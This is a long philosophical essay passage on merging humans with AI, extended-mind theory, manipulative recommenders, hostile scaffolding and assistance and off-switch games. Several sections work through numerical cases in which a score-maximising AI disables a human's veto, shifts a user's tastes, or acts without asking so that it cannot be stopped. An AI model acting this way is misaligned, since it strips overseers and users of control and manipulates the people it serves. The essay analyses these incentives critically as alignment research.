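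Oliveira also worries that people won't know which part of a coupled system made a decision. Clark describes the parity principle as a "veil of ignorance" because we apply it by judging what a component contributes without considering whether it is inside the head. Oliveira fears that AI would make this ignorance real, and that people couldn't stop an action if they couldn't identify its source. Licklider had already predicted that the human's and the computer's contributions would sometimes blend too thoroughly to separate. But the parity principle only covers what philosophers should ignore when they decide what counts as thinking, so someone can accept it and still keep a log of what her AI assistant did. Oliveira's fear applies better to the merger Musk describes, in which the AI's suggestions would feel like the person's own ideas.

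To deal with change over time, Oliveira adds a condition called maintainability. The human must keep evaluating whether the outside component is still reliable, trustworthy and accessible. If it no longer is, she must expel it, and the coupled system ends. He accepts that this condition may have been partly implicit in the original ones, but argues that Clark and Chalmers never stated it explicitly.

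Maintainability, like Clark's cognitive hygiene, is hard to combine with automatic belief. A human could combine them by relying on the assistant without question for most of the month and auditing it at the end. But the woman with the news assistant did audit it, and it passed.

One of Oliveira's reviewers asked what happens if the AI does the maintaining. This could easily come about without anyone plotting it. Auditing is dull, so a person might let the assistant that already handles their accounts and correspondence also write the monthly report on its own reliability. The AI, not the human, would then be checking the other three conditions.

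Oliveira answers that the AI must depend hierarchically on the human, down to its algorithms, before anyone releases it, and must have an off switch before coupling begins. Oliveira also says people should delay coupling with such systems until they understand them better.

The demand for dependence specifies the result we want but not how to get it. The off switch lets a person stop the AI, but she also needs a reason to use it, and the woman in December sees none. Delay would work as long as everyone delayed, but it isn't a test that an AI partner could ever pass. So Oliveira is right that trust needs renewing, but maintainability doesn't secure that trust when the AI can influence the person who renews it.

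A better remedy would use a judge from outside the pair. The woman could write down in January what she wants from the assistant, and a friend could compare that with its behaviour in December. This would catch the drift towards one-sided news. It might also catch changes of mind that she was glad to have had, so the friend would need some way to tell those from the drift.

### Why an AI might remove the human's power to interfere

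Oliveira goes further and claims that two intelligent agents will always struggle for control when they are coupled. He also says that a machine's ultimate goal is to avoid being switched off. Neither claim is true of every AI system, and staying switched on is more plausibly an instrumental goal. In 2021 niplav made a similar instrumental argument about people merged with AI. If the human can interfere with the AI's actions or goals, an AI that is not aligned with her can't fully achieve its goals, so it has a reason to remove her, or at least her power to interfere.

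Suppose a plan is worth 10 points to the AI if it is completed and nothing if the human stops it, and that she would stop it one time in five. The plan is then worth 8 points on average. If the AI can disable her veto for a penalty of 1 point, disabling it and going ahead is worth 9. A system that always takes the highest-scoring option will disable the veto whenever the penalty is less than 2 points. It could do this by cutting her off, keeping her ignorant of the plan, or changing her so that she no longer objects. Oliveira is concerned about the last of these.

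niplav considers a design in which the human can overwrite the AI's policy at any moment, and concludes that this safeguard would itself put the AI under strong pressure to take that ability away.

The argument assumes that the AI is a maximiser, meaning a system that always seeks the highest score available. niplav acknowledges this assumption and makes it because nobody has a satisfactory mathematical description of other kinds of optimiser. The conclusion depends on it, since a system content with any plan worth at least 7 points already has one worth 8 and needn't touch the veto. Having a goal doesn't make something a maximiser. The mouse in Kenton and colleagues' example has a goal, because it goes where the cheese is likely to be, but this doesn't show that it would do anything at all for a slightly better chance of cheese. niplav has therefore shown what to expect from a maximiser,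 but not whether real AI partners are maximisers. niplav also limits the conclusion, saying that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximiser.

niplav also doubts that merging would give people any new way to control an AI. Someone at a keyboard can probably do everything that someone with a brain-computer interface can do, such as giving feedback, inspecting a neural network or analysing a system's plans. The interface just makes it quicker. If it doubles the speed at which she can supervise an AI, then an AI that becomes twice as fast cancels the gain. She might be able to follow the AI's reasoning as it happens and notice when it goes wrong, which niplav counts as a real advantage. But if no form of supervision makes the AI safe in the first place, speeding it up won't help much.

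The AI might gain more from the connection than the person does. A device that writes signals to the brain would let an AI influence her without using words. niplav points out that humans evolved among people who tried to manipulate them by talking, so they have some defences against verbal manipulation. They never had to evolve defences against interference with their neurons. A device that only reads signals would avoid this danger, but the AI would still learn about her psychology more quickly.

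### When changing the user pays

niplav's argument concerns an AI that wants the human out of the way. Steering is possible with much less, and researchers have worked out a way to look for it in the design of a system before anyone runs it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which show a system's decision, the score it is trying to maximise and the other facts that matter, with arrows for what affects what.

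They define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, a system has one over some fact *X* if its score depends on how its decision changes *X*, apart from anything else the decision does. In symbols, for some decision *d*,

*E*[*U* with *X* as *d* would make it] ≠ *E*[*U*]

Here *U* is the total score, and both averages are calculated assuming the system otherwise follows an optimal policy, given what it has observed. On the left-hand side, *d* can affect the score only through *X*. The incentive exists if the two sides differ under every optimal policy.

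Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive over *X* if and only if its arrows lead from the decision to *X* and from *X* to the score. In their diagram of a recommender, the posts affect the user's later opinions, and those opinions affect what she clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to change them. Her original opinions also affect her clicks, and the system would benefit if it could choose them. But it can't, because no arrow leads from the posts to what she thought before she saw them.

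*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that a formal definition of intention has the same requirement. An agent can intend to bring about an outcome only if its decision affects that outcome and the outcome affects its score. On this definition, a recommender could intend to change someone's opinions without being conscious.

A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it would be. Whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers. The method also requires the designer to know what affects what. Like niplav's argument, it concerns optimal behaviour, so a system that isn't very good at maximising its score may have the incentive and never act on it.

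### A ten-week example

An assistant might make one suggestion a week for ten weeks and score 1 point each time the user accepts. If it serves the tastes she already has, she accepts with probability 0.6, so its expected score is 6. If it instead pushes her towards things that are easier to predict, she accepts with probability 0.3 for the first two weeks and, once her tastes have shifted, 0.9 for the remaining eight. Its expected score is then 2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.9 = 7.8, so an assistant that maximises its score will change her tastes.

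Nobody has told it to do this. Its instructions are to make suggestions that she will accept, which sounds like helpfulness. It doesn't have to deceive her either, and by the end of the ten weeks she accepts more of its suggestions than she would have otherwise.

The developer could instead score every suggestion by whether she would have accepted it at the start.

| How the developer scores a suggestion | Serving her tastes | Shifting her tastes |
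|---|---|---|
| By whether she accepts it at the time | 6 | 7.8 |
| By whether her original tastes would accept it | 6 | 3 |

With her original tastes, she would accept the new kind of suggestion with probability 0.3 each week, for a total of 3. Shifting her tastes now loses half the points, so there is no longer an incentive to do it.

In the table, the new suggestions score 1.8 points more than serving her does. They lose 3 points because they suit her original tastes less well, but gain 4.8 points, the difference between 3 and 7.8, because they change her. The whole advantage comes from changing her tastes, which is the risk shown by the arrows from suggestions to tastes to score.

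Which strategy earns more also depends on the length of the period. Over *n* weeks, serving her earns 0.6*n* points and shifting her tastes earns 0.6 + 0.9(*n* − 2). Serving her wins by 1.8 to 1.5 over three weeks, the two are equal at four, and after that the advantage of shifting her tastes keeps growing. The continuity argument gives her a reason to keep an assistant for years, which is far longer than it needs to make up the points it loses while changing her. Experiments on users would be needed to find out whether assistants in use behave this way.

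Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the pattern is general. Under weak conditions, if a developer scores a system over a long enough period by what the user wants at each moment, the system will have an incentive to influence the user. Shorter periods reduce this incentive but can create incentives for other kinds of influence.

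### Whose tastes should count

Scoring by original tastes works in the example because we assumed that her original tastes deserved protection. Carroll and colleagues describe a user called Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy post, because Bob dislikes it, and gains 100 for each later one, because by then his tastes have changed. If the developer scores by Bob's original tastes, the system doesn't show him conspiracy posts. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring began, the same rule makes the system keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". In another example, a man starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses his unhealthy habits of thought. If the developer scores the chatbot by what he approved of then, it may keep encouraging habits he would otherwise question.

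Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. If the story were about piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, many parents would want the system to press on. We can't tell from the figures 7.8 and 3 whether the assistant was leading its user towards something good or something harmful. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewarded influence that people might not want or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations.

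Few people regret how writing changed them, but we can't conclude from the woman's satisfaction after ten weeks that her assistant's influence was as harmless, because the assistant produced that satisfaction.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid judging which preferences are good. They treat a user's preferences as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. They then train the system only on the part of its effect on the score that doesn't pass through those preferences. In the ten-week example, the 4.8 points from changing the user would no longer count.

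They illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on that path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues instead score each plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. The short way is then worth nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

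That flexibility answers part of the complaint about lock-in. Each week, the assistant could score its plans by the user's tastes that week. If a friend introduced her to jazz, it would start to suggest jazz, but it would never gain by pushing her towards something new. But it would treat its own accidental effects on her like her friend's influence, so any change it caused by accident would become part of the next week's starting point.

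The method also requires estimating how her preferences would have developed under some default behaviour, such as random suggestions. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments can't establish this without further assumptions, so developers would have to rely on simulations or rough rules.

A test of the idea used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked came back more often. With the ordinary score, the system encouraged predictable users to visit and to become still more predictable. Removing the incentive slowed the change in users' preferences but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy in the recommendations. Even a system that recommended articles at random shifted users' tastes to some extent, and an accurate one shifted them faster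 because it kept showing people more of what they already liked.

So an AI partner can change a person without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only when the person's preferences are stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. Someone who trusts her assistant the way Otto trusts his notebook has given up some of that protection.

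## The view that goals were never the dividing line

The objection from goals rests on the claim that earlier extensions of the mind had no aims. That is true of Otto's notebook, since Otto wrote every entry himself. But a phone runs software that other people wrote for their own reasons, and people have always relied on the memories of others, who have goals of their own. Some writers therefore doubt that goals ever separated the safe extensions from the dangerous ones. If they are right, the objection needs a different premise.

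### Tools that work for someone else

James Williams, who worked at Google before he turned to philosophy, asks readers of *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018) to imagine a GPS device that takes them somewhere they didn't ask to go. A driver might blame a fault the first time, but she would get rid of the device if it kept happening. Williams complains that people put up with similar treatment every day from the technology that directs their attention.

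The driver typed in a destination, so she can compare it with where she ends up. Someone who opens a video app because she is bored hasn't chosen an outcome to compare with what she gets, so she is less able to tell when she has gone wrong.

Brown and Brooks, a philosopher and an evolutionary biologist, compare phones to parasites in *The six-legged smart phone*, a popular version of their 2025 paper *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?* According to the version on ScienceAlert, a parasite benefits from a close relationship that harms its host. Head lice, for example, feed on blood and cause itching without benefiting the host. Brown and Brooks argue that phones take people's time, attention and personal information in the interests of technology companies and advertisers.

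They don't think phones do only harm. In a passage of the paper that Downes (2025) quotes, they call phones "symbiotic partners" whose activity partly reflects the goals of the companies behind the phones and their apps. Biologists use "symbiosis" for several kinds of close relationship. Licklider's fig tree and its insect both benefit from theirs, which makes it a mutualism, while only the louse benefits from its relationship with its host.

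This gives a reason to deny that a phone is part of its user's mind, even if she consults it constantly and believes what she reads there. A tapeworm is inside its host and in constant contact with him, but it isn't one of his organs, because its activity serves the tapeworm. Clark and Chalmers could reply that their conditions concern the role something plays in a person's thinking, not who gains from it. An advertising jingle that a woman can't forget is in her memory, even though a firm put it there for profit. That seems a good reply about where the mind ends, but it doesn't reduce the phone's risks.

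A relationship can also turn from mutualism into parasitism. Cleaner wrasse, which are small reef fish, eat parasites off larger fish, and both benefit. But a wrasse sometimes bites off the larger fish's mucus instead. The larger fish feels the bite and may chase the wrasse away or go to a different one next time, which limits the cheating.

In *Smartphones*, a news release from the Australian National University (ANU), Brown says that evolution shows the importance of being able to detect exploitation and respond to it. Phone users are often bad at detecting it because it is hidden, and they find it hard to respond because they have handed over tasks such as memory and navigation to their phones. In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, Brown also says that the lack of friction between people and their phones makes phones useful but can be exploited.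 So easy access, like automatic trust, can make something a better extension of the mind while also giving a parasite more opportunity.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe how the change happened in social media. Companies first attracted many users and gained their trust, and only later looked for ways to make money from their behaviour. Clark's cognitive hygiene would have missed this if users vetted a service only when they joined.

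Technology companies have a huge advantage in information, so Brown and Brooks doubt that individuals can reliably restore the balance themselves, as the larger fish on the reef can when it feels a bite. They favour collective measures, such as Australia's under-age social media ban, and limits on addictive features and on the collection and sale of personal data.

### Hostile scaffolding

Philosophers who write about extended thinking have mostly discussed tools that help their users. In 2021, the psychologist Jesper Aagaard criticized this habit as a "dogma of harmony", which assumes that people and their technologies work together for the person's good.

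In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett describe the cases this assumption leaves out. They use "scaffolding" to mean anything outside a person that changes the mental demands of a task, such as a slide rule, which turns multiplication into sliding one scale along another. They call scaffolding hostile when it changes the task in a way that undermines the interests of the person doing it and serves someone else's.

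A bad calendar that wastes its owner's time isn't hostile, because nobody gains from it. It still isn't hostile if a business rival happens to gain. But it is hostile if the rival recommended the calendar in the hope that it would waste the owner's time, and it did.

Their main example is the slot machine. The Liberty Bell of 1899 had three reels with five symbols each, and a reel could stop on a symbol or between two of them. A player who watched long enough could learn roughly what the odds were, and when a reel stopped one place away from a win, she really had come close. In later machines, a random number generator determines the result and the reels only display it. Designers can make the generator choose from many more stops than the player can see and assign a disproportionate share of them to blanks. The industry calls this virtual reel mapping.

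Suppose each visible reel has ten stops, one of which is the jackpot symbol. A player would reasonably put the chance of three jackpot symbols at 1 in 10 × 10 × 10, or 1 in 1,000. But if each reel really has 64 virtual stops and only one is the jackpot, the chance is 1 in 262,144. If the designer also assigns 16 virtual stops to the blank above the jackpot symbol and 16 to the blank below, each reel will stop right next to the jackpot half the time instead of one time in five, and the player will keep thinking she has nearly won.

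The technique's inventor was open about its purpose, writing in his 1984 patent that it was important to make a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff" than it had.

Timms and Spurrett allow that a gambler may be happy to lose a little money for an evening's fun. But she has to decide repeatedly whether to stop, and her interests and the casino's diverge on that decision, because she stops losing money when she stops playing.

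Casinos also try to influence the decision directly. They record the value of every bet, how fast a player presses the button and when she takes breaks. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned a system to estimate what it called each player's "pain point", the amount she could lose before she gave up. Shortly before she reached it, an employee called a "Luck Ambassador" would bring her vouchers for meals, shows or more gambling. The most valuable players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as sending credits straight to the player's machine. In the incentive diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, an arrow would run from these credits to the player's mood, and another from her mood to the casino's revenue.

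The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that hostile scaffolding would be a serious problem. He accepted that someone could harm Otto by altering his notebook, but argued that someone who altered the maps in a subway station would not know who would read them or when, and so could hardly profit from the mistakes. Timms and Spurrett answer that a casino knows exactly who is playing and can respond to what she does. The same is true of companies that reach people through their phones. A company can use a phone both to learn where its owner is and what she is doing, and to act on that information.

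Goals in the simple sense therefore don't separate AI from everything before it. But the slot machine is a problem for the continuity argument as well as for the objection. If AI is more of the same, "the same" includes casinos and phones, and Altman, who welcomes the merge, thinks that phones already control us.

### Other people as parts of a mind

Clark and Chalmers let a spouse count as part of someone's mind, at least in an unusually interdependent couple, so they never required an extension to be without goals. They also suggested that the waiter at a diner's favourite restaurant might hold her beliefs about her favourite meals, and perhaps even one of her desires. The waiter has his own aims too. He may want a bigger tip, or the chef may have told him to sell off the fish.

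The psychologist Daniel Wegner studied how couples divide the work of remembering, which he called transactive memory. Each partner remembers some things and knows what the other remembers. For example, a woman may not know when the car is due for inspection, but she knows that her husband does.

In 1991, Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond published an experiment with 118 people who had been dating their partners for at least three months. The experimenters kept some couples together and paired other participants with someone from a different couple. Each pair studied items together without talking, and then each person took a memory test alone. The real couples remembered more than the pairs of strangers, presumably because each partner left certain topics to the other. But when the experimenters told the pairs who should remember which topics, the couples did worse than the strangers,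 apparently because the assigned division interfered with the one they already had.

This shows that two people, each with their own goals, can come to share the work of thinking without having to discuss it. It also suggests that an outsider who reorganises the arrangement can make both of them worse at that work, even without hostile intent. It doesn't prove that the husband's memory is literally part of his wife's mind.

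A partner with goals also has rights that a notebook lacks. Clowes and colleagues consider a rule that nobody may secretly change what is in a person's extended mind. If some of a woman's beliefs are in her husband's head, this rule could stop him from changing his own mind, which would violate his freedom of thought. By relying on him, she accepts that some of her beliefs are not hers alone to control, and most people would think that reasonable. A company that changes its assistant overnight can't use the same defence, because nobody's freedom of thought depends on the change.

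### Whether an extended mind makes an extended agent

Some philosophers draw the line at consciousness instead of goals. Tomczyk (2023), in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems*, accepts that a person's thinking can extend into a device but denies that the agent does too. In her view, an autonomous agent has to feel that it is the source of its actions and be aware of where its desires came from, and only the human part of the system can do this.

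Tomczyk supports this with an argument from Chalmers, who thinks that consciousness requires information to be directly available for controlling what a person does. The address in Otto's notebook has to travel from the page to his eye, to his visual cortex, and then to the parts of his brain that control his behaviour. Information already in the right part of the brain only has to travel part of the last step. So the notebook may be part of Otto's memory, but it isn't part of the conscious agent who decides to visit the museum.

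Tomczyk also describes a case in which Otto commits a crime he can remember only by reading his notebook. If the agent were Otto plus the notebook, we would be entitled to punish only the two together. She finds this hard to accept, though she doesn't treat it as a proof.

In another of her cases, a woman steers a wheelchair through a brain-computer interface. She intends to move, but an error makes the device take control, and it happens to move the chair the way she intended. She gets what she wanted, yet moving the chair was not her action. The case is useful in the debate about merging because it shows that a machine can carry out a person's wishes perfectly when she is no longer the one acting.

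Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza take the opposite view. They argue that once someone has consciously adopted a device and it has become deeply integrated with her thinking, it is part of her and no longer threatens her autonomy from outside. Their position helps explain why taking away a device someone depends on wrongs her so badly. But counting a device as part of someone doesn't change what it is designed to do. If a gambler knowingly signed up for a casino's tracking scheme and came to depend on it, the scheme would still be designed to keep her at the machine.

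Tomczyk's position is more plausible, but it gives the user less protection than it seems to. A feeling of control can be false. Some slot machines let players stop the reels themselves. Stopping the reels doesn't affect the result, but Timms and Spurrett cite a finding that players who use the feature seem to feel that it does, and play for significantly longer. Tomczyk also requires people to know how their desires arose, but a competent manipulator would try to hide that from them.

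She also limits her argument to devices without intentions. She says a human working with an artefact that had intentions would be more like a group, and leaves that case for another time. But that case is the one that worries people who raise the objection from goals. And even if she is right about who the agent is, this only settles whom to praise or blame. The pair could still be serving someone else's aims, as when a woman is the only conscious agent in the room but spends the evening as an advertiser hoped she would.

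In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues think that AI can broaden what its user is capable of as a moral agent, but can also undermine her autonomy and reduce her responsibility.

### Intentions that form with help

Tomczyk separates the person who decides from the things that help her. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think generative AI makes them hard to separate, because it can contribute while she is still deciding.

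The argument begins with a speaker at a conference who wants to describe the prose of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze but can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish the sentence. The opinion was already the speaker's, and the word becomes the speaker's too, even though the colleague supplied it. Software that completes a person's sentences plays the same role as the colleague.

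Their definition of midtended cognition involves an agent *X*, a system *Y* that generates things, and a product *Z*, such as a sentence. Midtention occurs when what *Y* generates becomes an essential part of *X*'s intentional production of *Z*, and *X* keeps some sense of being *Z*'s author. They call it conversation when a student asks a chatbot for an essay and gets one back. In midtention, the contributions are smaller, such as single words or musical notes, and come while the work is in progress.

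They call this fineness of grain "depth". They also measure "width", which is how much the system takes into account, from only the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read.

Feeling at ease with a tool used to be good evidence that it was doing what its user wanted. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo explain why it no longer is, using the example of a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements to improve her game. She may feel only that she is playing fluently, even though the racket predicts her movements and intervenes at a scale too fine for her to notice.

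Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo don't think that the AI is an agent with purposes. They call its output "purpose-structured" because the AI was trained on things that people made for purposes. It resembles road signs, which direct traffic without understanding it, except that the AI can generate new signs. Noller (2025) likewise wants us to govern language models as parts of extended human agency, not as moral subjects. But Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also resist treating the AI as just another tool, because it contributes things that the user didn't originate.

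An AI without purposes could still steer people. In one imagined case, a diner wearing AI glasses is hesitating over a long wine list. She has said she would like a fresh white, and a voice in her ear names one that goes with the fish, the weather and her tastes. Two other wines might have suited her just as well, but the producer of this one has paid for promotion.

It's hard to say what she has lost. She might have picked the same wine if she had noticed it, and she will probably enjoy it. But the payment influenced her choice, and if nobody told her about it, this is manipulation as defined earlier. It is also much harder to detect than the fault in Williams's GPS, because she had no earlier goal for anyone to change, and the producer helped to set the one she formed.

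### Conflicting goals and greater ability

People who see AI as a break with the past can accept all of these examples. They reply that a slot machine's design stays the same until somebody revises it, but an AI can build a model of a particular person and change its approach in the middle of a conversation. For example, if a woman says she is leaving because she has to be up early, an AI whose goal is to keep her talking can use that information to try to persuade her to stay, whereas a slot machine can't respond to it.

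Casinos weaken this contrast a little, because their tracking systems already predict when a particular player will leave and respond while she is still at the machine. But they are trying to influence only whether she keeps playing, with a few tools such as credits and free drinks. An AI that someone consults about her work, health and marriage could adapt to her in all three areas, and could also influence her by giving her reasons.

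Human partners have goals and can adapt in conversation, so they need a different reply. A husband and wife usually have roughly equal power. He forgets things as often as she does, and she can read his moods about as well as he can read hers. He also has reasons to be loyal that don't depend on her usefulness to him, since he loves her and would suffer too if she were ruined. The waiter's reasons are weaker, but he would like her to come back, and she can read the menu herself.

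Some husbands, however, control their wives' money and cut them off from their friends. In those marriages, the husband's goals conflict with his wife's and he has more power than she does, which is the combination people fear in an AI. The fact that people have always relied on their spouses is no reason for such a wife to feel safe.

A partner can be more capable than you without being dangerous. A doctor knows far more medicine than her patient, and may sometimes earn more by operating than by waiting. Patients can still trust doctors, partly because most doctors care about them and partly because licences, lawsuits and second opinions protect them. These protections don't require the patient to know as much as the doctor. An outside judge, like the friend who reviews the news assistant, could similarly protect an AI user who has neither of Brown and Brooks's two abilities, provided the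 judge has both.

The objection should therefore be that an extension of the mind is dangerous when it serves goals that conflict with the user's, and does so too effectively for her, or anyone acting for her, to detect and resist. Writing and notebooks rarely fit that description. Modern slot machines and some phone apps do, but only for part of a person's life. A capable AI partner could fit it for nearly everything the user thinks about.

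This version is weaker than the original claim. On this view, having goals isn't enough to make an AI dangerous, and the argument doesn't apply to an AI too weak to achieve its goals. The danger also depends on facts about particular systems and the people who use them, so neither the long history of harmless tools nor the novelty of AI is enough to show whether an AI is dangerous.

The conflict needn't come from a company, either. Clowes and colleagues imagine an AI that has learned to anticipate its user's desires from a detailed record of her past behaviour. When she goes on a diet and gives up takeaways, the AI keeps showing her special offers and pictures of her favourite chicken dish, and then a pizza arrives that she didn't order. The AI is still acting on the desires she had before the diet. This is only a nuisance if the AI isn't very persuasive, since she can send the pizza back,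 but if it can predict exactly when her resolve is weakest, she will probably give up the diet.

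## The view that alignment is the hidden precondition

Musk and Altman both recommend merging with AI as protection against it, but niplav's argument about maximisers suggests that the AI would have to be safe first. If an AI has a reason to take away a person's power to interfere with it, connecting her to it more closely doesn't remove that reason. niplav concludes that for merging to help, the AI "must already be aligned, or not a maximizer".

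This view holds that merging with a more capable goal-directed AI is good for a person only if the AI is already aligned with her, so merging can't be the way to align it. Someone could agree that a good merger requires an aligned AI but still hope that merging would align it, just as some couples marry first and come to trust each other afterwards. Defending the view therefore requires showing both that alignment is necessary and that it has to come before the merger.

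### The claim that merging makes the AI share your aims

The usual argument against requiring alignment first is that an AI that is part of you will share your aims because it is you. Strad suggests cautiously, as an intuition, that if AI became part of us, its motives would be "intrinsically tied to ours", more strongly than if we had programmed them in. Strad also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give us full control of it. Estep is less cautious and rejects the standard view of AI and humanity as separate parties whose interests may or may not match.

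"It is you" could be a definition or a prediction. As a definition, it means that nothing counts as part of a person unless it shares her aims. Any merged AI would then be aligned with her, but we would have to check its aims before calling the connection a merger. The definition therefore can't reassure anyone who is deciding whether to connect.

*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi 2026) comes close to this view. Shi ranks relations between humans and AI from tool use up to full cognitive integration, in which the two jointly keep and revise a record of events that must fit the human's goals and values. Shi thinks nobody has shown that any existing pair has reached this level. A pair could depend on each other heavily for years and stay at a lower level, so on Shi's account closeness doesn't guarantee shared goals.

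As a prediction, "it is you" means that the AI's aims would move towards the person's once the two were connected. That might happen, but something would have to cause it. If engineers wire a neural network to someone's brain and train it to maximise a score, it will still learn to pursue whatever raises the score. Even being part of a person doesn't guarantee sharing that person's aims. A gambler's craving is part of her, but it works against what she wants for herself.

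### What a brain-computer interface could contribute

The philosopher Robert Long (2021), in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, distinguishes three things that brain-computer interfaces might offer: enhancement, which makes people more intelligent; merger with AI; and "alignment aid", the use of brain data to improve methods for aligning AI.

Enhancement might help indirectly, because more intelligent researchers might solve the alignment problem sooner. But niplav points out that researchers who make AI more capable could use the same devices and would speed up too.

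Using brain recordings to help align an AI is more promising, and it doesn't require anyone to merge with one. Someone who answers an AI's questions for half an hour gives it a few pages of text. If a device also recorded her brain activity, the AI would have much more to learn from, and might pick up reactions she couldn't easily put into words. Developers could collect this data from volunteers and finish training the system before connecting it to any customer. This fits the precondition claim well, since the alignment would come first.

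However, an AI can learn what someone values without coming to pursue it. A con artist may understand his victim's hopes better than her friends do. One reply in the forum thread *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* similarly argues that the hard part of alignment is getting an AI's thinking to aim at a chosen target at all, not getting it to understand human values. It also warns against giving an unaligned system access to anyone's brain.

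The proposals are also at an early stage. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a proposal to label a large collection of brain recordings with the values they relate to, then train a model on it. A summary of another workshop that year, the Foresight Institute's *BCI(s) for AI Alignment @ WBE Workshop 2023*, lists a lack of testable hypotheses and limited access to human data among the field's problems.

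niplav mentions one kind of merger that could change what the joint system pursues. Engineers would find the part of an AI most likely to produce harmful plans, such as the part that plans far ahead, remove it, and have a person with a brain-computer interface do that work. The AI would handle the short-term steps. Here the human supplies the long-term goals because the machine has no part that could supply others, so this is a real counterexample to the claim that merging can't produce alignment.

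This arrangement would be hard to keep, though. niplav expects that once AI is better than people at most of the work, the human will be the slow part of any such pair, and systems without a human may outcompete the pair. The owner would then have a commercial reason to put the machine planner back. To create the arrangement at all, engineers would first have to find the planning in a neural network and remove it cleanly.

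### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical model of an AI that serves someone whose wishes it doesn't yet know. It defines a game between a human and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Only the human knows what she values, but both players receive the same payoff, which is how well things go by her values. The payoff at each step is *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and *θ* stands for the human's values.

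The robot's goal should be for a person to get what she wants, whatever that turns out to be, rather than to copy her desires. A robot that watches her in the morning can learn that she wants coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee.

In such a game, the human often does better by teaching the robot what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a woman who needs paperclips and staples. She can make two items in total, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignores the robot, she will make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects people to act this way, and starts with no information about her preferences, will conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own two items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot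 that understands the signal will make 50 of each, worth 50.

The human and the robot do better in this game by adapting to each other, as Clark would expect. This gives some support to the hope that a close relationship can improve an AI's service to its user. But the game assumes from the start that the robot's payoff is the same as the human's, so it can't explain how the robot came to have that payoff. An AI that was maximising its developer's sales could learn just as much about her preferences from her paperclips.

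Alignment with a user consists of a commitment to serve her and knowledge of what she wants. Coupling can supply much of the knowledge. The claim that alignment must come before coupling is therefore most plausible when it concerns only the commitment.

### When an AI would let its user stop it

The same four researchers applied this idea to the off switch in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In their game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait while she decides whether to stop it. Being switched off is worth 0. The robot is trying to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what the action is worth to her.

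Suppose an assistant could accept a job offer on a woman's behalf. From what it knows of her, there is an 80% chance that the job is worth +10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Accepting at once has an average value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. If the assistant asks her first, and she judges correctly, she will take the good job and refuse the bad one, so asking has an average value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Asking is better by 4 points on average because one time in five she will refuse a bad job that the assistant would have accepted.

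Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the human judges correctly, the robot never loses by waiting for her decision, and it gains whenever it is uncertain whether the action would help or harm her, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

But if an assistant is certain that accepting is worth +10 by its own measure, perhaps because the employer pays a commission, it is in the same position as the maximiser facing a veto. If it expects her to refuse one time in five, acting at once is worth 10 and asking is worth only 8, so it would avoid asking. Connecting the assistant to her brain wouldn't change either figure unless it changed what the assistant was trying to achieve.

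A well-meaning assistant may also fail to ask if it is certain about what she wants. If it is sure that the job would be good for her and thinks she might refuse it by mistake, it too does better by going ahead without asking. So the assistant needs some doubt about what she wants, as well as a commitment to serving her.

It must also think she is good at judging. In the job example, suppose she judges correctly with probability *q*, whether the job is good or bad. Asking her is then worth 8*q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 12*q* − 4.

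| How often she judges correctly | Value of asking her | Value of accepting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 8 | 4 |
| 90% of the time | 6.8 | 4 |
| 75% of the time | 5 | 4 |
| Two times in three | 4 | 4 |
| Half the time | 2 | 4 |

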